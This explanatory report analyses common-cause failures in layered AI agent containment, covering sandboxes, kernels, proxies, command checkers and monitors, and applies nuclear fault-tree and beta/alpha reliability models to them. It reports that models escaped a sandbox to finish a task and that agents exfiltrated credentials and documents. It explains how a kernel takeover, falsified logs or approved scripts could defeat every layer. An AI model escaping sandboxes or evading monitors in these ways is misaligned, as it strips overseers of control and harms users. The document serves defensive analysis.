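# Common-mode failures across layered AI containment and monitoring

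## The defences around an AI agent and the components they share

AI agents are software systems in which a language model picks the next action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a request over a network, and ordinary programs carry it out. Organisations that run agents usually use several defences, called *layers*. They check actions before they happen, restrict what the agent can access, inspect what it sends out and monitor what it does, so that a harmful action that gets past one layer still has to get past the others. But several layers may depend on the same component, such as an operating system, a network path or a password. When a *shared component* fails, the layers that depend on it can fail too. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and many people loosely use "common-mode failure" to mean the same thing.

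### Agents and sandboxes

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. A language model alone only produces text. When that text contains a request to run a command, the scaffolding runs it and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces its next request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds memory, outside data sources and planning to these parts, and notes that some agents start sub-agents.

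An agent usually acts with the authority of whoever started it, so if an engineer can delete a database, the engineer's agent usually can too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, sorts the resulting risks by where they start: a user may ask for something harmful, the model may do something nobody asked for, or an outsider may attack, for example by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (a "prompt injection"). Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

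Asking a person to approve each step is a weak defence. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and they paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Another defence is to run the agent's code in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment. The University of Cambridge writes in a guide for its developers that the damage a tricked agent can do "is bounded by what it can reach".

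In an internal Anthropic exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's intent had none to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

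### Four kinds of layer

*Verification before execution* allows or blocks a proposed action before it runs. Claude Code's "auto mode" does this with a classifier, a model that sorts commands into acceptable and unacceptable. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and allows about 17% of "overeager" ones (its *miss rate* for commands that go beyond the agent's task).

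An *execution constraint* limits what code can do, regardless of who wrote it or why. In the sandbox described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude Code can change files only in its working directory and can connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both limits on the agent's own commands and on every script and program the agent starts.

*Output filters* inspect the content of what leaves the system. A list of approved servers is an execution constraint, since it limits only where data can go. According to Anthropic's documentation, the network sandbox in Claude Code restricts destinations but does not otherwise inspect the traffic. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, a malicious file got the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went through because Anthropic's own address was on the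 approved list. The fix was an output filter that examines each request to that address and passes only those carrying the session's own token.

*Runtime monitors* follow an agent's behaviour and raise an alarm. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes OpenAI's system for its internal coding agents, in which a language model reviews each agent's tool use and written reasoning and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. The March 2026 version reviewed each session after it had ended. A monitor of that design can uncover a pattern of misconduct but cannot stop the first harmful act.

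### Kernels, containers and controllers

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system. To open a file, start another program or send data, a program has to send the kernel a request, known as a system call, which the kernel grants or refuses. The simplest way to let an agent use a computer is to run its commands as ordinary programs on that machine. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, said in a July 2026 talk that the technology news site The Stack reported that this approach is fast. But the agent's code interacts directly with the kernel of the host (the underlying machine), he said, and a flaw in that kernel could give the code control of everything.

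A *container* restricts what an agent can see and use. The host's kernel, which the container shares with everything else on the machine, enforces all of these restrictions. It hides other programs, files and networks from the agent, caps its use of memory and processor time, and can refuse selected system calls. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel, and a *hypervisor* runs several virtual machines on one physical computer with help from the processor. Bhardwaj argued for "microVMs", or stripped-down virtual machines, because an agent that takes over the inner kernel must also break the hypervisor or the simulated devices around it to escape. He described escape as much harder, not impossible.

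A *network proxy* is a program that relays traffic. If a container has no other route out, everything the agent sends goes through the proxy. An *orchestration layer* starts, places, configures and stops containers across many machines. Kubernetes is the best-known example, and the central part of such a layer is the *cluster controller*. A *service credential* is a secret key or token that a program uses to prove its identity to another. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal these credentials when organisations leave them unchanged, protect them poorly or share them among several agents. A thief then acts under a trusted identity, and detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may not flag the activity. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps credentials for code repositories outside the sandbox. A proxy checks each operation and only then attaches the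 real credential.

### An example deployment

Suppose a software company runs an agent that fixes reported bugs. The agent, meaning the scaffolding and every command it runs, is in one container on one Linux server. The company has installed a layer of each kind on that same server.

| Layer | Where it runs | Where its evidence comes from | What carries out its decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command checker (verification before execution) | A program on the host, outside the container | The text of each proposed command, which the scaffolding sends | The scaffolding, which runs or drops the command |
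| Container limits (execution constraint) | The host's kernel | The system calls themselves | The host's kernel |
| Outbound filter (output filter) | Inside the proxy, a program on the host | The content of requests passing through the proxy | The proxy, which forwards or drops the request |
| Monitor (runtime monitor) | A program on the host, outside the container | The agent's session log, and the kernel's record of programs started and connections opened | The cluster controller, which stops the container at the monitor's request |

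All outbound traffic from the host goes through one proxy, including the calls that the agent, the command checker and the monitor make to the outside firm that hosts their language models. One cluster controller, on a separate machine, configures all four layers by setting the command checker's instructions, the container's limits, the filter's rules and the monitor's alerts. The checker, the proxy and the monitor log in to that controller with the same service credential. Each of these choices saves the company some money or effort, and none looks reckless on its own.

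The four layers use quite different methods but depend on many of the same components. One uses a language model to judge text, and another applies fixed rules to system calls. The kernel enforces the container limits, runs the other three layers as programs and writes part of the record that the monitor reads. The controller is designed to change settings, so it can change those of all four layers without exploiting any flaw. The proxy supports its own filter, and the checker and the monitor also need it to reach their models.

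### The trusted computing base

In computer security, the *trusted computing base* now means all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a given security guarantee to hold. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a report from the US research organisation MITRE, defined the term more narrowly as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms.

Because the definition refers to "a given guarantee", the base can differ from one guarantee to another. The guarantee that no customer data leaves the example company's server except through the outbound filter depends on the server's hardware, the kernel, the software that starts containers, the proxy, the controller, and whoever holds a credential that can alter the controller's settings. It does not depend on the command checker, since it would hold even if the checker approved every command it saw.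 The base for the guarantee that no destructive command ever runs would include the checker and the scaffolding.

Recent agent designs treat the agent as untrusted. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) counts the isolation layer, the monitor and the host as the trusted computing base, and assumes that the agent and its model may be fully hostile. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposal for an agent operating system, makes the same division and recommends that designers first ask which components they must trust to constrain such an agent.

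Engineers generally want this base to be small, because any part of it can break the guarantee. But a small base does not make the layers separate. Four layers that all rest on one compact, well-tested component have a smaller base than four layers on four machines, but a fault in that component can make all four fail.

### Anderson's three requirements

The standard test for a component of this kind comes from the US Air Force in the early 1970s, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, identified the central threat as a "malicious user" who is entitled to run programs on the machine and uses them to subvert the operating system on which everyone's security depends. An agent running its own code in a container is in much the same position. Anderson also wrote that if a team of hired attackers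 failed to get in, the only possible conclusion was that the system's security state was unknown.

The second volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), explains why the operating systems of the day resisted any better proof. They ran to 100,000 instructions or more, nearly all with complete privilege over the machine, so every part had to be right and nobody could practically check that it was. Anderson's remedy was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that compares each access a program attempts with what its user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

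- It must always be invoked, for every program, including the operating system itself.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests to assure that it is correct, which Anderson equated with being capable of proof.

Several recent papers assess agent defences against this standard. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined three widely used coding agents and found that rules written into the model's prompt meet none of the standard's requirements. It also found that access checks tend to sit in individual tools, so when one tool blocks an action, the agent can still carry it out by another route.

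The example company's command checker has this fault. It checks what the scaffolding submits, but it does not monitor what a script does once approved. The agent cannot rewrite the checker, which runs outside the container. However, the agent writes the text that the checker judges, and the scaffolding that carries out the verdict runs inside the container with the agent. A large language model is also too large for anyone to verify in Anderson's sense. Hempel and colleagues accept this about the language model that decides doubtful cases in their own design, so they leave it out of the trusted computing base.

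The container limits do better. They apply to every system call, whichever program makes it, and the agent cannot change them as long as the kernel is sound. But the Linux kernel, which enforces them, is too large. Its source code runs to tens of millions of lines, and even the part that one server loads is far larger than what Anderson already considered too big to validate.

The outbound filter could perhaps be made to pass. All network traffic goes through it, provided the kernel leaves the container no other route, and a filter with a few simple rules might be short enough to check thoroughly. But it has to interpret whatever the agent sends, and custom-built components of this type have a poor record. Across its products, Anthropic found the established hypervisors and system-call filters dependable, while "our custom allowlist proxy was the piece that failed".

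The monitor receives information about an action only after the action has begun, and one of its two sources is a log that the agent helps to write. It is therefore not a reference monitor, despite its name.

So none of the four layers meets all three requirements, and all four depend on the same kernel and controller for what tamper-resistance they have. Better designs reduce this problem but do not remove it. *Kairos* puts its monitor at the edge of a microVM, where a tool call and a script the agent wrote both appear as the same file and network operations. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, it cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. But Hempel and colleagues assume that the monitor is small and tamper-proof, and they exclude attacks that escape the isolation layer, so the 2.7% describes a system in which both the monitor and the isolation layer are intact.

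According to Anthropic, the virtual machine around Claude Cowork had six main isolation mechanisms. Two worked from outside the machine's inner kernel and would still hold if an agent gained full control inside the machine. The other four depended on that kernel, so compromising it could defeat all of them. Anthropic deliberately kept these four minimal because it relied mainly on the outer two for isolation.

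The fictional company has no such outer pair on its server. All four of its layers run on one kernel and are configured by one controller, so the company first has to ask whether a single fault can defeat the whole stack. If the layers failed independently, it could multiply their miss rates to get a very small combined rate.

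## Common-cause failure, shared dependency and cascade

Much of the method for answering that question comes from the nuclear industry, because a reactor also relies on several safety systems that back one another up. A 1975 fire showed the industry how one event could disable them at the same time.

### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall. *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report, states that workers had opened the original seal there to add more cables. According to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), the candle ignited a temporary polyurethane seal, and the fire spread quickly to the cables and caused heavy damage in the cable spreading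 room and the Unit 1 reactor building.

The cable spreading room lay directly below the control room for Units 1 and 2. Cables from the control room's switches, gauges and alarms ran down into it and then out to equipment across the plant, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire at the Nuclear Plant* explains. The emergency cooling systems and their backups therefore shared a route. The fire burned for more than six hours. It destroyed over 1,600 cables, according to *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, a factsheet from the campaign group NIRS. Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems, and Unit 2 lost most of its own. The Union of Concerned Scientists credits the plant's workers with preventing core meltdowns.

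Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, took the Browns Ferry fire as evidence of a weakness in defence in depth, since a common cause can defeat several barriers. US regulators had issued guidance on the physical independence of electrical systems in February 1974, but the plant was an older design. Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976), in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, pointed out that its construction permit dated from 1966 and that much of what seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before it. From 1980, NRC rules required owners to show that a fire in any one area would leave at least one system able to cool the core. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* describes a key remedy, routing a system's cables far enough from its backup's that one fire could not damage both.

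### What counts as a common-cause failure

The standard definition comes from Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall, whose *Guidelines on Modeling Common Cause Failures in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1998) the NRC published as NUREG/CR-5485. Several failures form one common-cause event if they meet four criteria:

- Two or more components fail or degrade, or have a defect that would have made them fail if the plant had called on them.
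- They do so close enough together in time to put the system's task in doubt.
- The failures have a single shared cause, and something couples the components to it.
- Each failure occurs within the component's own boundary, meaning the parts that the analyst has chosen to count as that component.

Under the definition's wording about defects, a defect that makes two software filters mishandle the same kind of request counts from the day the company installs them, even if no attacker ever sends such a request. The definition also covers partial losses. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates 405 common-cause events at US nuclear plants from 1997 to 2020. Only 69 were complete, meaning that the whole group of components failed.

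How close together two failures must be to matter depends on the task. If emergency pumps have to run for a day after an accident, two breakdowns matter if they both happen within that day, but not if they happen a year apart with a repair in between. An AI agent might copy a database in minutes, so a short simultaneous outage of two layers could be enough to let it do so. A defect that goes unnoticed in both layers for months leaves them exposed the whole time.

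The criterion about causes covers both the *root cause*, which is the basic reason a component failed, and the *coupling factor*, which is the property that exposed other components to the same cause. At Browns Ferry, the root cause was an open flame next to a flammable seal. The coupling factor was location, since cables for different systems ran through one room. Removing either would have prevented the joint loss, but the coupling factor is often the better target because removing it does not require foreseeing the root cause. Putting the cables in separate rooms keeps one fire from destroying them all, whether a candle or an electrical fault starts it.

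The industry standard for nuclear risk assessment lists four coupling factors for analysts to consider: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. All four have close equivalents in software. Two layers may handle the same traffic, run on the same host, contain the same code, or receive the same faulty update at the same time. Buying from two suppliers does not necessarily remove the design factor. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, guidance for its own risk models, warns that components from different manufacturers may share a design.

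Engineers call the likelihood that a failure involves several components an alpha factor, and it varies with the cause of the failure. In the starting estimates that Ma and colleagues report, failures with an environmental cause, such as fire or debris, are two to three times as likely as the average failure to involve several components. Failures that begin inside a component, for instance through wear, are about half as likely as average to involve several.

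Analysts apply this to a *common-cause component group*, a set of usually similar components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause. The NRC's models mostly group redundant components within one system, such as two pumps that do the same job, because the failure data come in that form. Choosing a group involves judgement. If a plant's backup generator differs enough from its emergency generators to need separate failure data, the guidance generally excludes it from the emergency generators' group. The guidance notes that this can understate the risk, since the same people may maintain all the generators.

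By that practice, the example company's four layers would not form a group, because they do different jobs in different ways. An analyst who looked only for similar components would miss the kernel and the controller. Finding them requires tracing what each layer needs to work.

### Dependency, common mode and cascade

The criterion about boundaries separates common-cause failure from *functional dependency*, in which a component stops working because it has lost another component it needs. The fire at Browns Ferry damaged the cables directly, so the cables suffered a common-cause failure. An undamaged pump could still fail to start because it had no power or control signal. An analyst who drew the boundary around the pump alone would attribute its loss to a functional dependency on the cable. An analyst who counted the cable as part of the pump would call the loss of several pumps a common-cause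 failure. Either description is sound if the analyst uses the same boundary throughout.

*Common-mode failure*, in its strict sense, also requires the components to fail in the same way. Two filters fail in the same mode if one bad update makes both pass every request. If the update instead makes one filter pass everything and the other block everything, the cause is still common but the modes differ. Two layers that fail from one cause may therefore still provide some protection. In this example, the blocking filter stops harmful requests, but it also causes an outage by stopping all the legitimate ones.

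In a *cascading failure*, one component's failure creates conditions that make another fail, and the failure may spread further. Suppose the example company's monitor stalls, its unread records fill the disk, and the command checker then crashes because it cannot write a temporary file. The checker can work without the monitor, so this is not a functional dependency, and no single cause directly struck both components. Cascades usually take time, which gives the company a chance to interrupt them, for example with an alarm when the disk is nearly full.

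Digital control systems in nuclear plants raise the same classification problem. Ma and colleagues call a common-cause failure *internal* when redundant channels of a digital system fail together, for example because they run redundant software for the same function. They call it *external* when a single digital failure affects many components, possibly in several systems with different functions. They say the external kind does not fit the traditional definition of common-cause failure, although people sometimes mean it when they worry about common-cause failure in digital equipment. They call it an intrinsic dependency and say analysts should model it explicitly, instead of treating it statistically as they treat hardware.

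The example company's kernel is of the external kind, because the four layers are not redundant copies and the company already knows that all four need the kernel. The company should therefore model the kernel's failure as a separate event and work out its consequences, rather than fold it into a general estimate of how strongly the layers' failures are correlated.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

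The usual tool for that is a *fault tree*. The analyst chooses one unwanted outcome, the *top event*, and works backwards to the faults that could produce it. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), an NRC manual, describes two basic connections between faults. An AND gate means the higher event occurs only if all the faults below it occur. With an OR gate, any one of them is enough.

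Their simplest example is a reactor that gets its water through two pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and one valve through which all the water passes. No water arrives if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail. With V for the valve, A and B for the pumps, a plus sign for "or" and a dot for "and", the top event T is:

T = V + A·B

Each term is a *minimal cut set*, a combination of faults that is just enough to cause the top event. The pumps back each other up, but the valve has no backup.

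For the example company, let the top event be that customer data leaves the server and no layer stops it or raises an alarm. The tree has an AND gate at the top with four branches, one for each layer, because all four must fail to act. Under each branch is an OR gate with the ways in which that layer can fail. Each layer has a failure of its own: the checker approves the command (C), the container limits leave the data within reach and a way to send it (L), the filter passes the request (F), or the monitor stays silent (M). Two further events appear under every branch. The agent's code may take control of the host's kernel (K), or the controller may send all four layers settings that disable them (S). Written out, the tree is:

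T = (C + K + S) · (L + K + S) · (F + K + S) · (M + K + S)

Either K or S satisfies all four brackets without help from anything else. Multiplying out, and dropping every combination that contains a smaller sufficient one, leaves:

T = K + S + C·L·F·M

The four layers form one cut set of four events, as the company intended when it bought them. The kernel and the controller are each a cut set of one, like the valve. Adding a fifth layer on the same server, under the same controller, would add a fifth event to the last term but leave K and S as cut sets of one.

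Event K means that the code ran and also took over the kernel. Code cannot attack the kernel until it runs, so it must first get past the command checker, perhaps inside a script that the checker approved without seeing what the script does. The *Fault Tree Handbook* tells analysts to build such dependencies into the definition of an event.

The tree still leaves out joint failures that are not caused by a named component. For example, the two pumps might share an undiscovered manufacturing defect. Analysts account for this possibility by adding an event, "both pumps fail from a common cause", which becomes another single-event cut set beside the valve. An engineer can inspect the valve and look up its failure rate, but the estimate for the pumps' joint failure comes from records of similar pumps that failed together.

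Mixing the two kinds of evidence causes errors in both directions. The NRC's guidance found that some of its plant models had placed the same diesel generators in several overlapping groups, which can overstate the risk. The company would similarly count kernel failures twice if it listed the kernel as K and also included those failures in a statistical estimate for the layers. But if it left K out and relied on an estimate from tests in which the kernel never failed, it would omit the risk of kernel failure altogether.

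Fault trees also depend on the top event. Suppose the worry is instead that a script the agent started earlier deletes files on the server and nobody notices. The outbound filter has no part in this, since nothing leaves the machine. A crash of the proxy (P) now matters, because the monitor needs the proxy to reach its language model and also to ask the controller to stop the container. The cut sets become:

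T = K + S + C·L·M + C·L·P

P does not appear in the tree for stolen data, because a crashed proxy also closes the only way out.

Analysts of large fault trees often calculate only the cut sets with one or two events, since the product of many small probabilities is usually negligible. Vesely and colleagues caution that multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and that the true probability for a set of two or more events may be considerably higher. In the extreme case, when one fault always causes the other, the probability of both is the probability of the first.

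### Five cases

Suppose two copies of one output filter run on separate machines so that one can take over if the other breaks. An attacker sends a request that the filter's code misreads, and both copies pass it. This failure meets all four criteria: both filters have the defect, they fail on the same request, they share a cause through their common design, and the fault lies in each filter's own code. It is also a common-mode failure in the strict sense, and an internal one in Ma and colleagues' terms. The second copy still helps if only one machine loses power.

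Two different monitors, one a language model and the other a set of fixed rules, might run on a single kernel. If the kernel crashes, both stop. The fault lies outside both monitors, so this is a functional dependency, and the kernel goes into the fault tree as a named event. The company could give each monitor its own machine, so that a random crash would no longer stop both. But if both machines run the same version of Linux, both have any flaw in that version, and an attacker who knew the flaw could use it on each. This is a possible common-cause failure rather than a functional dependency, because the kernels are separate but share a design.

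Different monitors may also share a smaller part, such as a library that reads log files. A comparable failure occurred in 1998 at an unnamed nuclear plant described in the NRC's guidance. The plant deliberately used both electric-motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, but the packing failed in both types. The guidance nevertheless advises treating such shared parts as an uncertainty rather than modelling them explicitly, because the data are so thin. A software company is in a somewhat better position because it can at least list the libraries each monitor uses.

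Another functional dependency exists if the company sends its logs to a separate machine through the same proxy that carries outbound traffic. A proxy crash then stops both, this time with opposite effects on safety. No data can leave, so the network path has *failed closed*. But the logs no longer arrive, and if the agent's scripts are allowed to keep running without them, monitoring has *failed open*. The two failures have the same cause but different modes. Whether the company is worse off depends on how much harm a script can do without a network connection. If the unsent logs then fill the disk and stop something else, the failure has started to cascade.

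A monitor can also keep running while it receives false data. The *Fault Tree Handbook* distinguishes a failure, in which a component breaks, from the wider notion of a *fault*, in which the component may work properly and still do the wrong thing. In one of its examples, a drawbridge opens at the wrong moment because the attendant gave the order, which is a fault but not a failure. Likewise, a monitor that reads a falsified record and reports that all is well is working properly on bad input, and a routine check that it is running would find nothing wrong. In the example deployment, an agent that controlled the kernel could falsify the kernel's record and also lift the container limits. The event in the tree therefore has to be "the monitor raises no alarm during the harmful action", because "the monitor breaks down" would exclude this case.

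The hardest case to classify is when two AI judges from different suppliers both approve the same harmful action. Neither program crashed, and both received accurate evidence. Both failed when the company needed them, so the case easily meets the criteria about failure and timing. The shared cause is harder to establish. If each judge misses one harmful action in ten and the misses are unrelated, both will miss about one in a hundred by coincidence, so a single shared miss is weak evidence of a shared cause. If they both miss five in a hundred, there probably is one, such as similar training data, the same instructions, or a type of action that any judge would find difficult. The company can only learn how often this happens by measuring it, and would enter the result in the tree as an estimated joint failure, because there is no component to inspect. If both judges had instead approved a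 script because the scaffolding sent them its name without its contents, the company could identify the component responsible and fix it.

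## How much protection remains when layers share a cause

The example company wants to know its stack's *joint miss rate*, the share of harmful actions that all four layers miss. It can measure each layer's miss rate by testing that layer alone, but how it should combine the four rates depends on how much the layers tend to miss the same actions.

### The multiplication rule

If the layers fail independently, the joint miss rate is the product of the separate miss rates. Suppose each of the four layers misses 10% of harmful actions. Out of 10,000 such actions, the command checker approves 1,000. The container limits fail to stop 100 of those, the outbound filter misses 10 of the 100, and the monitor fails to flag one of the 10. The joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

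Independence here means that each layer does as well on the actions the others have missed as on harmful actions in general. This is a demanding assumption because the 1,000 actions that got past the checker are not a random sample of harmful actions. They may be unusually well disguised, or the checker may have missed them because of a fault that also affects the other layers.

The protection that layers provide depends heavily on how correlated their failures are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

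If the company can't assume that the layers fail independently, it can be sure of much less protection. *SAGE*, which proposes a safety architecture for generative AI, shows that the joint miss rate can never exceed the lowest miss rate of any single layer, because an action that gets past every layer has also got past the best one (Eslamimehr, 2026). Four layers that each miss 10% could therefore have a joint miss rate anywhere from zero to 10%.

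Miss rates also vary with the type of attack, so the company should apply the rule to each type separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example with assumed detection rates. A malicious instruction typed by the user got past the model alone 40% of the time, and past the model, an input classifier and an output filter together 6% of the time. An instruction hidden in a retrieved document got past the model 80% of the time, and adding the input classifier cut this only to 76%, because it cannot see retrieved documents. None of the three layers stopped unauthorised retrieval. Only access control on the documents did, so the company would have just one layer of protection against that attack.

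### The floor set by a shared component

Now suppose that in 1% of attempts a component that all four layers need fails and disables them all. In the example deployment, this could be the kernel or the controller, the events K and S in the fault tree. Call the probability c. In a share c of attempts, the shared component fails and the harmful action gets past everything. In the remaining share, 1 − c, the shared component works and the layers fail independently, so the action gets past all four with probability p1·p2·p3·p4, where p1 to p4 are their miss rates. Adding the two cases gives the joint miss rate P:

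P = c + (1 − c)·p1·p2·p3·p4

With the example's numbers, this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.010099, or about 1.01%. That is roughly 100 times the rate the company would get by multiplication alone.

Almost all of the 1.01% comes from c. A fifth independent layer that also missed 10% would bring the rate down to 1.001%, stopping about nine more harmful actions per 100,000 attempts. A hundred more layers would still leave it at 1%, because extra layers cannot bring the joint miss rate below c. Halving c would cut the rate to about 0.51% without any new layer.

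Eslamimehr proves that the formula gives an upper limit, since a shared failure may not always disable every layer, and concludes that anyone who has to guarantee a target joint miss rate must keep c at or below that target. If the company's target is 1 in 1,000 and c is 1%, it can't show that it has met the target, however much it improves the layers. If it reduces c to 1 in 2,000, the product of the layers' miss rates can also be about 1 in 2,000, which four layers with 10% miss rates easily achieve.

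A shared cause matters more when the layers are more reliable. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes this point about any pair of protective barriers. For instance, if two barriers each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. A shared cause that disables both once in 10,000 demands makes joint failure about 100 times as likely.

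A component that combines other components' results can also limit how reliable the whole system can be. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) analyses a system in which three AI agents vote on an answer. If the program that combines the votes fails, the system fails, so adding agents cannot make the system more reliable than that program. Sending disagreements to a human reviewer would take some decisions away from the program, but the reviewer also makes mistakes.

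When the worry is stolen data, c should include only shared failures that could let data leave. A proxy crash that blocks all traffic disables the outbound filter, but it does not belong in c because no data can get out. The miss rates p1 to p4 must come from tests in which the shared component was working. If the company measured them over all attempts, each would already include the 1% of shared failures and would come out at 10.9% instead of 10%.

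The risk over many attempts also depends on what "1% per attempt" means. If the shared component has an independent 1% chance of failing on each attempt, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 100 harmful actions gets past every layer. If the 1% is instead the company's estimate of the chance that its kernel has a flaw the agent can use, there is a 99% chance that the kernel holds every time and a 1% chance that every attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then about 2%, although the expected number of successes is still about one.

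### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often estimate what fraction of a component's total failure rate comes from shared causes. They call this fraction the *beta factor*, or β. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the idea to Fleming and notes that it is still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems.

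Let q be the probability that one layer fails. The model splits q into a shared part, βq, which takes out every layer in the group, and an independent part, (1 − β)q. For n similar layers:

P ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

The sum is slightly inexact because it ignores the small chance that both kinds of failure occur at once. In the example, q is 10%. If β is also 10%, the shared part is 1% and the independent part is 9%. The joint miss rate for four layers is 0.01 + 0.09⁴, which again comes to about 1.01%. Other values of β give these results:

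| β | Joint miss rate, two layers | Joint miss rate, four layers | Four layers, compared with multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.01% | the same |
| 1% | 1.08% | 0.11% | 11 times as high |
| 10% | 1.81% | 1.01% | 101 times as high |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.00% | 500 times as high |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 1,000 times as high |

A β of 1% hardly matters for two layers that each miss a tenth of actions, because they will often miss the same action by coincidence anyway. Four such layers rarely all miss the same action by coincidence, so the same β makes their joint miss rate 11 times as high as multiplying their individual miss rates suggests.

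The beta-factor model and the formula with c agree in the example because 10% of 10% is 1%, but they differ when the layers improve. If the company halves every miss rate to 5% and β stays at 10%, the floor in the beta-factor model also halves, to 0.5%. That is reasonable for two copies of one filter, where better programming would remove both shared and separate defects. It is wrong for the kernel, because better instructions for the command checker would reduce its misses without making the kernel any harder to attack. The company should therefore keep the kernel and the controller in c, as the fault tree does, and use β only for layers that resemble each other.

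β is also hard to apply when layers have different miss rates, because it is a fraction of q and such layers have no single q. *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses the failure rate of the strongest of the three agents and treats a fraction of that as shared. This at least keeps the shared failure rate within its limit, since the agents cannot all fail together more often than the strongest one fails.

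### The alpha-factor model

In the beta-factor model, a shared failure always takes out the whole group. A real one may take out two layers of four. The *alpha-factor model* allows for this with a separate fraction for each number of failed components. In a group of m components, αk is the share of failure events in which exactly k of them fail. Ma and colleagues give the estimator, which is a ratio of counts:

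αk = nk / (n1 + n2 + … + nm)

Here nk is the number of recorded events in which k components failed.

Suppose the example company has recorded 100 failure events. A single layer failed in 90 of them, two layers failed in 6, three layers failed in 3, and all four failed in 1. Then α4 is 1 in 100. If the failures were spread evenly across the four layers, each layer failed in about 29 events, and in just over six of those at least one other layer also failed. An analyst who turned this into a beta factor would get about 22%, and would treat all six of those events as losses of the whole stack when only one was.

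For a pair of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues report an α2, the share of failure events in which both pumps fail, of 1.07 in 100. The figure is 3.47 in 100 for failures with an environmental cause, 1.94 for human error and 1.52 for design faults. The overall figure is lower than all three because it averages over all failures, many of which have causes that seldom affect both pumps.

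An alpha factor is a share of failures, so an analyst also needs to know how often a component fails to calculate the probability of losing both. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, calculates this probability for emergency diesel generators. A generator fails to start about 2.2 times in 1,000 attempts, and about 0.87% of failure events take out both generators of a pair. Multiplying the two gives about 19 joint failures per million attempts, compared with about five from independent failures that happen to coincide. Shared causes therefore account for about four-fifths of the cases in which both generators fail, even though they are behind less than 1% of failure events.

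The 0.87% figure depends on how plants test their generators. Staff usually test them in turn and check the others if one fails. A test of either generator can reveal a fault that affects both, but a fault in only one can be found only by testing that generator. Shared faults therefore appear more often in the records than they would if plants tested both generators at once. Degonish found that an analyst who wrongly assumed simultaneous tests would get 1.45% from the same records. A company recording failures of its AI layers would likewise need to note whether each test covered one layer or the whole stack.

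### Correlation between two layers

To estimate beta or alpha factors, someone has to decide which failures had a shared cause. For two layers, the company can avoid that decision. It can run the same harmful actions past both and record which ones each layer missed. The correlation between the two sets of misses, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the layers always miss the same actions. Eslamimehr gives an exact identity for the joint miss rate:

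P = p1·p2 + ρ·√[p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2)]

The first term is the multiplication rule. The second corrects for correlation and is the covariance of the two layers' misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0.

For two layers that each miss 10%, the square-root term is 9%, so the joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times ρ. With a ρ of 0.3, it is 3.7%. The first layer alone would miss 10%, so the second catches 63% of what gets past the first, compared with 90% if the layers were independent. A positive ρ means the second layer is more likely to miss an action that the first layer also missed, but it still catches some of those actions as long as the overlap is incomplete.

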